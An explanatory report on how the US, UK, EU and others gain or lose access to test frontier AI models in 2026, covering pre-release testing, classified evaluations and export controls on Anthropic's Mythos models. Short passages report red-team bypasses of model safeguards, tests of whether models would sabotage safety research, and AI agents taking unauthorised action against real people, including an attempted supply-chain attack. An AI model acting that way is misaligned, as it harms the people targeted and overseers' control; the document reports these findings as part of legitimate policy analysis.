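# Knowledge gaps between the United States, the United Kingdom and other states on AI security risks

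## How governments find out what a frontier model can do

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, though newer models have since overtaken all three. Some frontier models can find and exploit flaws in software, and some might help a person make a weapon, so governments want to know what each new one can do. Few governments can examine a model before its developer releases it. The rest rely on what they can learn after release or what others tell them. The resulting difference between what two governments know about AI models and their risks is a knowledge gap.

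Suppose a health ministry asks its security officials whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. A US official can ask colleagues who ran the model before its release with the safeguards switched off, and perhaps others who measured it against a secret benchmark. A British official can ask the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's own testing body, but will see secret American findings only if the US shares them. A German official will probably begin with what AISI or the developer has published, may get a briefing from an ally, and can try the product once it is on sale. A Kenyan official can read the same publications but has fewer allies to ask and may have no colleague who knows how to run such a test. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called British access to models before release "really, really unique" and, according to ITPro's *Reports*, said that only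 the United States had it too.

### From laboratory tests to second-hand reports

Governments learn the most about what a model can do by testing it before release, without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters. If a model with these safeguards refuses to attack a hospital, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but very little about whether the model could have carried out the attack. Developers therefore often give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is the American testing body and is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations,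 including some of unreleased models.

AISI, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, in two ways. The first was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a program or server to reach a hidden piece of text. Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* that the model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. A month later, AISI tried a newer version on two ranges. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

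That comes close to answering the health ministry's question. But AISI noted in its April findings that its testers had explicitly directed the model to attack, had given it network access, and had used vulnerable networks. The findings don't show how the model would fare against a hospital with a competent security team on watch. Testing that would require a range that includes such a team.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards to measure how much effort an ordinary customer would need to reach the dangerous capability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

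To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear device or a nerve agent, testers must know which of its answers are right, and many of the right answers are classified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evaluations in which CAISI and the Department of Energy's national laboratories use classified datasets to measure chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A taskforce called TRAINS connects the agencies. It began in November 2024 with the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), ten Energy Department laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* puts its membership at more than ten agencies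 by May 2026. Among America's allies, Britain and France have nuclear weapons programmes, so they could check a model's answers on warhead design. Germany and Kenya would lack the classified data to do this even if they had the model.

Since the summer of 2026, American secrecy has also covered cyber tests. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, the agency for signals intelligence and the protection of classified networks, then decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official both sets the standard and applies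 it, with no outside check and no public definition of a covered model. The White House finalised a framework for the testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials in other countries therefore have no public document that shows where the threshold is, even though cleared American officials may know that a new model has crossed it.

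Once a model is on sale, a government can open an account like any other customer, but it must use the model with the safeguards that the pre-release testers could switch off. It can still learn much about ordinary uses that the product allows, including defensive ones such as checking a hospital's own software for flaws. Not every model reaches general sale. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from it because it considered the model too powerful. Governments can also lose access to models already on sale. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the company cut off every customer to ensure it complied. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the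 UK* (2026) argues that the episode changes how far British infrastructure should rely on foreign models.

Anyone can read published reports, but they contain only what the publisher chose to include. Developers issue their own test results with many releases. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of government testing, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The US government now publishes less. In a letter at the end of June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that publication had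 stopped. CAISI's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt may affect findings on American models more than those on foreign ones.

Officials abroad who see only a published score also cannot rerun the test on software used in their own country. An official in Nairobi can learn that a model completed a cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, but not how it would perform against the software that Kenyan hospitals use.

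Allies can fill in some of this by briefing one another. According to its blog, AISI informs allied governments, among others, and in May 2026 it announced an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. After the Mythos tests, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI and that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers", as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A briefing can include information that no one would publish, and the recipients can ask questions. However, the government giving the briefing chooses what to share, and the recipients cannot check it without the model.

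A government needs nobody's permission for the last route, which is to test an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, strip out its safeguards by further training, and test it on a copy of a real hospital network. No foreign ministry can withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded. But the tester learns about an older level of capability. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models, whose developers keep the weights, had four to seven months earlier.

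### What CAISI and AISI may demand

Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model for testing. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its agreements from that year bear the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary and gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations only. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre has little legal basis, but a bill that would write it into law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

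Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that gaps could follow if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

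Yet a request from Washington puts more pressure on a company than one from London. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Export controls let the government stop a product from reaching foreigners. They do not entitle CAISI to test it, but a company that has seen the department use them has an obvious reason to agree to testing.

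AISI has more money than CAISI but no comparable leverage over AI companies. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports £66 million in funding a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. CAISI receives $10 million, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI has no legal power to obtain a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. Its access can also depend on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It dropped the request after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

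The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called in July for a regulator with power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Narayan defends the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation, as eWeek noted in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A British statute would bind companies that do business in Britain, but it would not settle what an American company should do if the US government ordered the opposite.

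Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. An international network of such bodies has existed since 2024. Kenya was a founding member, while Germany took part only through the European Union, so membership is a poor guide to testing ability. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, a power that neither the British government nor CAISI has. But the Act governs models on the European market, and the Commission has much less power over a model that a company has not yet released there.

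### Secrets and who may pass them on

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can get through a brand of firewall common in hospitals, and classifies the finding. Anyone who wants to read it must first have a clearance, which a government grants after background checks and which covers secrets up to a certain level. The reader must also need the information for their work, a condition officials call need to know. An analyst who tracks submarines would not be allowed to read the finding, even with a high enough clearance. Anyone who receives it needs the consent of the agency that produced it before passing it on. Intelligence services call this originator control, or the third-party rule.

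If the NSA shares its finding with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defending networks, cleared staff there can read it and look for the same firewall in British hospitals. They need the NSA's permission to tell the German government or to put the details into a public warning. The NSA can agree, refuse, or offer a version without the technical details. Agencies usually refuse for fear of exposing how they learned something; CSET notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share with AI companies for the same reason. With AI models, a detailed account of how the testers drew the capability out may also serve an attacker as instructions.

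Originator control sorts states into tiers, even if nobody draws up a ranking. The government that ran the test knows what it found. It can share the result most easily with states with which it already has agreements and secure channels. For the United States, those are mainly the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain has an advantage within that group on this subject because it has its own test results to trade. Germany is a NATO ally with people cleared to receive American secrets, but it is outside the Five Eyes and depends more on case-by-case decisions. Kenya works with the United States and the UK against terrorism, but that does not clearly give it a need to know about a language model. China receives nothing through this route and has to rely on its own models and on what others publish.

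The originator must approve each step down the tiers separately, and if it refuses or does not reply, nothing changes. The excluded state may not know there is anything to ask for, because the NCSC may be unable to acknowledge that the finding exists.

Commercial secrecy also limits the sharing of findings that no government has classified. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the two institutes know by the risk of sharing it with the wider network. Under its scheme, testing standards and software should go to everyone. Pre-release test results are a grey area once the model is out. Before then, those results and access to the model itself should stay out of the network, though the institutes might share them privately with particular trusted allies. One reason is that more recipients make a leak more likely. Another is that AISI depends on goodwill,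 and a company may stop supplying information if the institute shares its secrets. A British official who wants to brief the German government on an unclassified result may therefore have to ask the developer first.

### No access, no clearance, no staff

A government may be unable to answer the hospital question because it cannot run the model, because it is not allowed to read others' findings, or because it employs nobody who could use either. Discussions of allied access tend to treat these as one problem, although the remedies have little in common.

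Lack of access is the simplest case. The German government could have many able testers and still know nothing first-hand about an unreleased American model unless the developer or the US government gave it access. Lack of clearance divides people more than countries. It shuts out most German officials from an American secret, but also the security manager of a hospital in Ohio, who is better placed than any intelligence officer to act on the finding. Giving Germany the model would help neither the officials nor the manager if the secret lay in the dataset used to grade the model's answers.

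The shortage of staff gets less attention than the other two problems but may do more damage, because it can lead to a wrong answer, while they lead to no answer. Finding out what a model can do takes skill. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on ChatGPT, and a less practised team might have given up after two and reported that the safeguards had held. A ministry that tries a few prompts, watches the model fail and concludes that its hospitals are safe is worse off than one that knows it has not tested. AISI gives away some of its testing software, notably a toolkit called Inspect, which other national institutes already use. This makes it easier to start testing, but governments still need skilled staff. For the official in Nairobi, an account with unrestricted access to the newest model would be of limited use until someone there could build a range and interpret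 the results.

The shortage also affects richer states. CAISI lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026 and the next a few months later, and other staff have also left. It had no permanent head in November. Outsiders cannot tell how far the NSA makes up for this shortage, because its benchmark and results are classified.

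## Who was given access and who was refused, April to December 2026

Most decisions in 2026 about who could examine the strongest AI models concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos family. In April the company chose the users itself. In June the US government took over that choice by order. It later lifted the order but kept a say in who got the models, and by September outsiders could not tell whether the company or the government had excluded a particular tester.

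### April and May: Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco) and two are security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It had discussed the model with US officials, but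 it presented the restriction as its own decision.

The first users were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which mentions one foreign exception, Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had the model before the announcement. Besides the hacking tests it published in April, it tested whether saved pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and another model, Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research if a company set them to work on it.

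Other governments learned that the danger existed, but few of the details. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that the software's makers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. For many of the rest it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it had the details, but nobody can work out the flaw from it. A German official could therefore know that her ministry's computers almost certainly contained serious flaws without knowing where they were.

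Keeping unfixed flaws secret is normal practice, and it protected Germany too, because the ministry would receive the same repairs as everyone else. Lack of access mattered more for software that no Glasswing partner maintains. A national tax system or a regional hospital's records program may have no users outside one country, and only someone with both the model and the code could search it for flaws. The only bank among the named partners was American, so a European supervisor also had no obvious partner to ask how her own banks' systems would fare.

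The European Union pressed for access through the spring. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported both events. It also reported a warning from European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier that once the Commission's AI Office could enforce the EU's AI Act in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

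That threat had some force. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, including for failing to hand over a model for evaluation, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. But it could impose these fines only from 2 August, and CMS questioned whether EU law applied to Mythos at all in the spring.

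Anthropic gave way over the last weekend of May, when it told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks as saying that, before ENISA could use the model, the two sides still had to agree on how the agency would keep its access secure.

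On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. The first 50 or so partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new partners as suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and makers of widely used software. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

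Anthropic did not name the countries, so the announcement does not show whether Japanese, Canadian or Indian organisations were among them. A water company's access also does not give its government the same knowledge. The company can scan its own code and fix what it finds, but it has no reason to measure how far the model would get in an attack on somebody else. A ministry preparing for such attacks would want to know that.

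### June: the directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Foreign officials could buy Fable 5 for three days after its release.

On Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable 5. Reuters obtained the letter (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026), and Bloomberg reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable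 5's safeguards. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home countries (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

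Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent many of these to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular buyers in China, and it does not publish them. A letter covering every foreigner was new, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

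The letter relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

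Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Anthropic's customers use its models in much this way, sending and receiving text while the weights stay on the company's servers. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power. On the second ground, Mayer Brown accepts that these models could plausibly interest Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to restrict people of every nationality. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has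 employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

The order made no exception for allies, so a tester at AISI needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Testers had to apply to Commerce, because Anthropic could not grant access on its own authority, even to a government it had worked with for years.

American officials could still examine the models after the public lost access. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Officials abroad had to choose between two conflicting accounts. The US government thought the bypass serious enough to justify an unprecedented order, while Anthropic called it narrow. Without Fable 5, a German or Japanese agency could not test the technique itself.

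Simula, a Norwegian research institute, could still study the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic describes its own tests of the models. It compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says its aim was to judge how open and checkable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models. Such an analysis can show that a claim lacks support, but not whether the claim is true.

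### Late June: Americans first

In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure. The French government could not use the model, even though a French employee of an approved American power company now could.

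OpenAI faced a similar restriction, though no letter to it from Commerce is publicly known. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mayer Brown evidently describes the same episode, without naming the company, and adds that the developer told the government who the partners were.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for exports of the Mythos and Fable models. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter informing Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and reports that the withdrawal came 18 days after the first order. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

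Accounts of when Mythos 5 came back differ, partly because they describe different events. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, reports that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government gave approval on 26 June. Anthropic added a note on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored", but not everyone who had used Mythos 5 before the shutdown had it back. The original statement says that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, domestic and international, and Techzine also reports that Mythos 5 remained with approved American organisations after the controls ended.

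From 30 June, a foreign Glasswing partner's access to Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but the partner still had to wait while Anthropic and US officials talked. In one respect this was worse for the partner than the order, because a company can apply for a licence or, like Legion LegalTech, challenge the requirement in court, while an understanding that neither side has published is much harder to contest.

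Anthropic also promised the US government more than it had before. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, lend them technical staff during testing, provide computing power, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. The list includes no similar offer to other governments. By the end of the dispute, American officials and some favoured American companies knew more about Anthropic's models than they had in May.

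### September: Mythos 5.1 and the European agency

Britain was shut out only briefly. In July Anthropic included AISI's cyber range results in the system card for a new model, Opus 5. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it weaker at hacking than the leading American closed models. AISI had access to Mythos 5 as well. During cyber tests that summer, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

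On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times, which broke the story, called it the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of US organisations, repeated that it was working with the US government to admit others, and gave no reason for leaving out AISI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, and that officials feared American companies were turning protectionist.

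AISI could still read Anthropic's published test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The testers had removed some of the browser's usual defences, so the score does not show that the model could break into an ordinary user's computer. AISI could have tested the new model on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", the simulated networks it had used to test Mythos Preview, and compared the results directly.

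AISI also lost the chance to repeat an evaluation in which its staff had recently seen agents act without permission. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". METR, an American research group, tested the new model's ability to carry out AI research, and three outside firms attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. AISI could buy Fable 5.1, but the model's safeguards would have interfered with many of the hacking tasks in which agents had earlier acted without permission.

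The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the episode "just the start of what is to come".

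ENISA's access expanded in the same fortnight. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

Some accounts say the offer made to ENISA in May was later withdrawn, but the known dates are equally consistent with a delay. The June order came less than two weeks after the offer, while the parties were still negotiating security terms, and after it ENISA needed an American licence to use the models. ENISA got access five months after Mythos Preview was announced and three months after Mythos 5 was released. Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days earlier, and ENISA did not have it. The agency could begin to answer questions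 about the risks from the spring, but an attacker with the newest model might be able to do things the agency had not seen. The Commission credited discussions with Anthropic for the access. Its new power to impose fines may have helped, though the Commission did not claim to have used it.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

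The ONCD asked for a delay rather than ordering one, but a delay can amount to a refusal for a tester who needs to see a model before release. If American agencies finish their review the day before launch, AISI gets the model at about the same time as the public and loses its best chance to find a fault and have the developer fix it before anyone can exploit it.

A senior US official told Politico that having the US review models first had "been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That would help explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. American agencies may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Outsiders cannot tell, because the request was never made public and neither company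 would comment on it.

It is also unclear which models the request kept from AISI. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) says September's releases marked the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

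On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI their models before release. Reuters repeated the story, as carried by The Straits Times, but got no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The request was public for the 17 days between the two news reports, but it may well have been in force for longer.

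The reported reversal removed an American objection, but it applied only to Britain and did not oblige any company to give AISI anything. In October, as in August, AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, though everyone involved now knew how quickly the US government could intervene.

### Where matters stood in December

By then Anthropic had changed how it chose users for its restricted models. From 6 October security teams could apply to an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and Glasswing's members moved into one of them. Vetted organisations can use the newest model in the series through this programme and a similar one for life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company no longer describes its restricted models as for American organisations only, so foreign applicants may have a chance, but it has not published a list of those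 accepted. Price is also less of an obstacle, since Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did.

A government agency that joined such a programme would still be a customer. Its version of the model would have fewer blocks than the public one, but the agency would get it after release and could use it only for purposes that Anthropic had approved.

AISI examined GPT-6 Astra and did not get Mythos 5.1, but it is uncertain whether it tested the autumn's other models before release. Its access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would have depended on how strictly the companies followed the ONCD's request. Mythos 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out after the reported reversal, when American policy no longer prevented access, but AISI may not have received them. Astra is the only one of these models on which AISI has published a blog post. The lack of posts on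 the others is weak evidence that it did not test them, since its tests of Opus 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card and had no post of their own.

The EU had access through ENISA and was preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of the year. Germany and Britain published a joint statement on AI safety on the day the US lifted its controls, and Australia made an agreement with AISI in May. AISI's summaries of the statement and the agreement do not mention access to models. For Japan, Canada and India, the announcements show only that some of their companies might belong to Glasswing.

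The difference between public and restricted models matters most for countries further from the alliances. When Anthropic released the 5.1 models, customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, according to the technology site tbreak. In the table, "none known" means that no government or company named in this account has reported such access.

| Government | Testing before release | Access to restricted models | Other means of finding out |
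|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through CAISI and other agencies | Yes; American organisations regained Mythos 5 first | Classified tests; Anthropic's misuse reports before publication |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra; not Mythos 5.1; later models uncertain | Mythos 5 by the summer | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI |
| European Union | None known | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber; no Mythos 5.1 in September | ENISA's tests of GPT-6 Astra; legal power to demand a model, with fines since August |
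| Germany | None known | None known at national level | EU work; joint statement with Britain |
| Australia | None known | None known | Agreement to share research findings with AISI |
| Japan, Canada, India | None known | None known; local companies may belong to Glasswing | Published reports and public models |
| United Arab Emirates | None known | No Mythos 5.1 at its September launch | Public models, including Fable 5.1 |
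| China | None known for American models | None known; the June order cited its military intelligence services | Its own developers' models; published reports |

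## The case for American testing first and limits on foreign access

The US government wants to test new American models before other governments do, and to be able to block foreign access when it sees a danger. Its officials mostly give defensive reasons. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a country that gets it early has time to make repairs. For example, a new model might find a way into a water company's control software. If American agencies had the model a month before attackers did, they could find the flaw, have the software's maker write a patch and get the water company to install it. If attackers got the model on the same day, they might break in before the patch was ready. Stan reports that officials gave this reason in September for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI.

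The executive order of 2 June gives agencies work to do in the extra time. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, must form a clearinghouse with willing companies to look for flaws, confirm them and coordinate patches. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Without such work, early access would warn officials of a danger but leave the hospitals as exposed as before. Supporters of the policy can add that foreigners benefit too, because a patch for a widely used product goes to all its users.

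Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use Anthropic's models, which is why Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent the June letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An adversary could steal the weights and keep a permanent copy, or take over a legitimate user's account. It could also use distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek of doing this, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

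On this view, each additional organization with access adds some risk, even a friendly one. A foreign testing body that works through the developer's servers doesn't hold the model's weights, so they can't be stolen from it. But its account may have fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer's, which makes the account more attractive to thieves, and its reports may describe how to get past the remaining safeguards.

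Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed source who said the June order stemmed partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order. Even if the suspicion was right, nobody has said publicly whose access was compromised, so this is not evidence that foreign partners are riskier than American ones.

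The senior official told Politico in September that the United States should go first "because they're American companies." OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to American law, and if one of their models helped someone black out a city, Americans would expect their own government to have foreseen the danger. Governments also routinely control sensitive exports by their own companies. As Loveless (2026) presents the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for American authority over access, but someone could accept it and still think that shutting out Britain was a poor use of that authority.

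Officials are least open about the last argument, that the United States can bargain with access to its models. If it holds back its best models instead of giving them to every ally on the day of release, it can ask for minerals, favourable regulation or help in containing China in return. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* presents the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances. It quotes Trump as saying that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe is losing its way, but he doesn't offer access in return for anything in either remark. The EU and several European governments did join Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was restricting their access to models. However, the EU's spokesman said of its digital laws that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

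The bargaining argument is also hard to reconcile with the fear of leaks, because if a partner's access is dangerous, a minerals agreement does not make it safer.

### The instruments, from invitation to order

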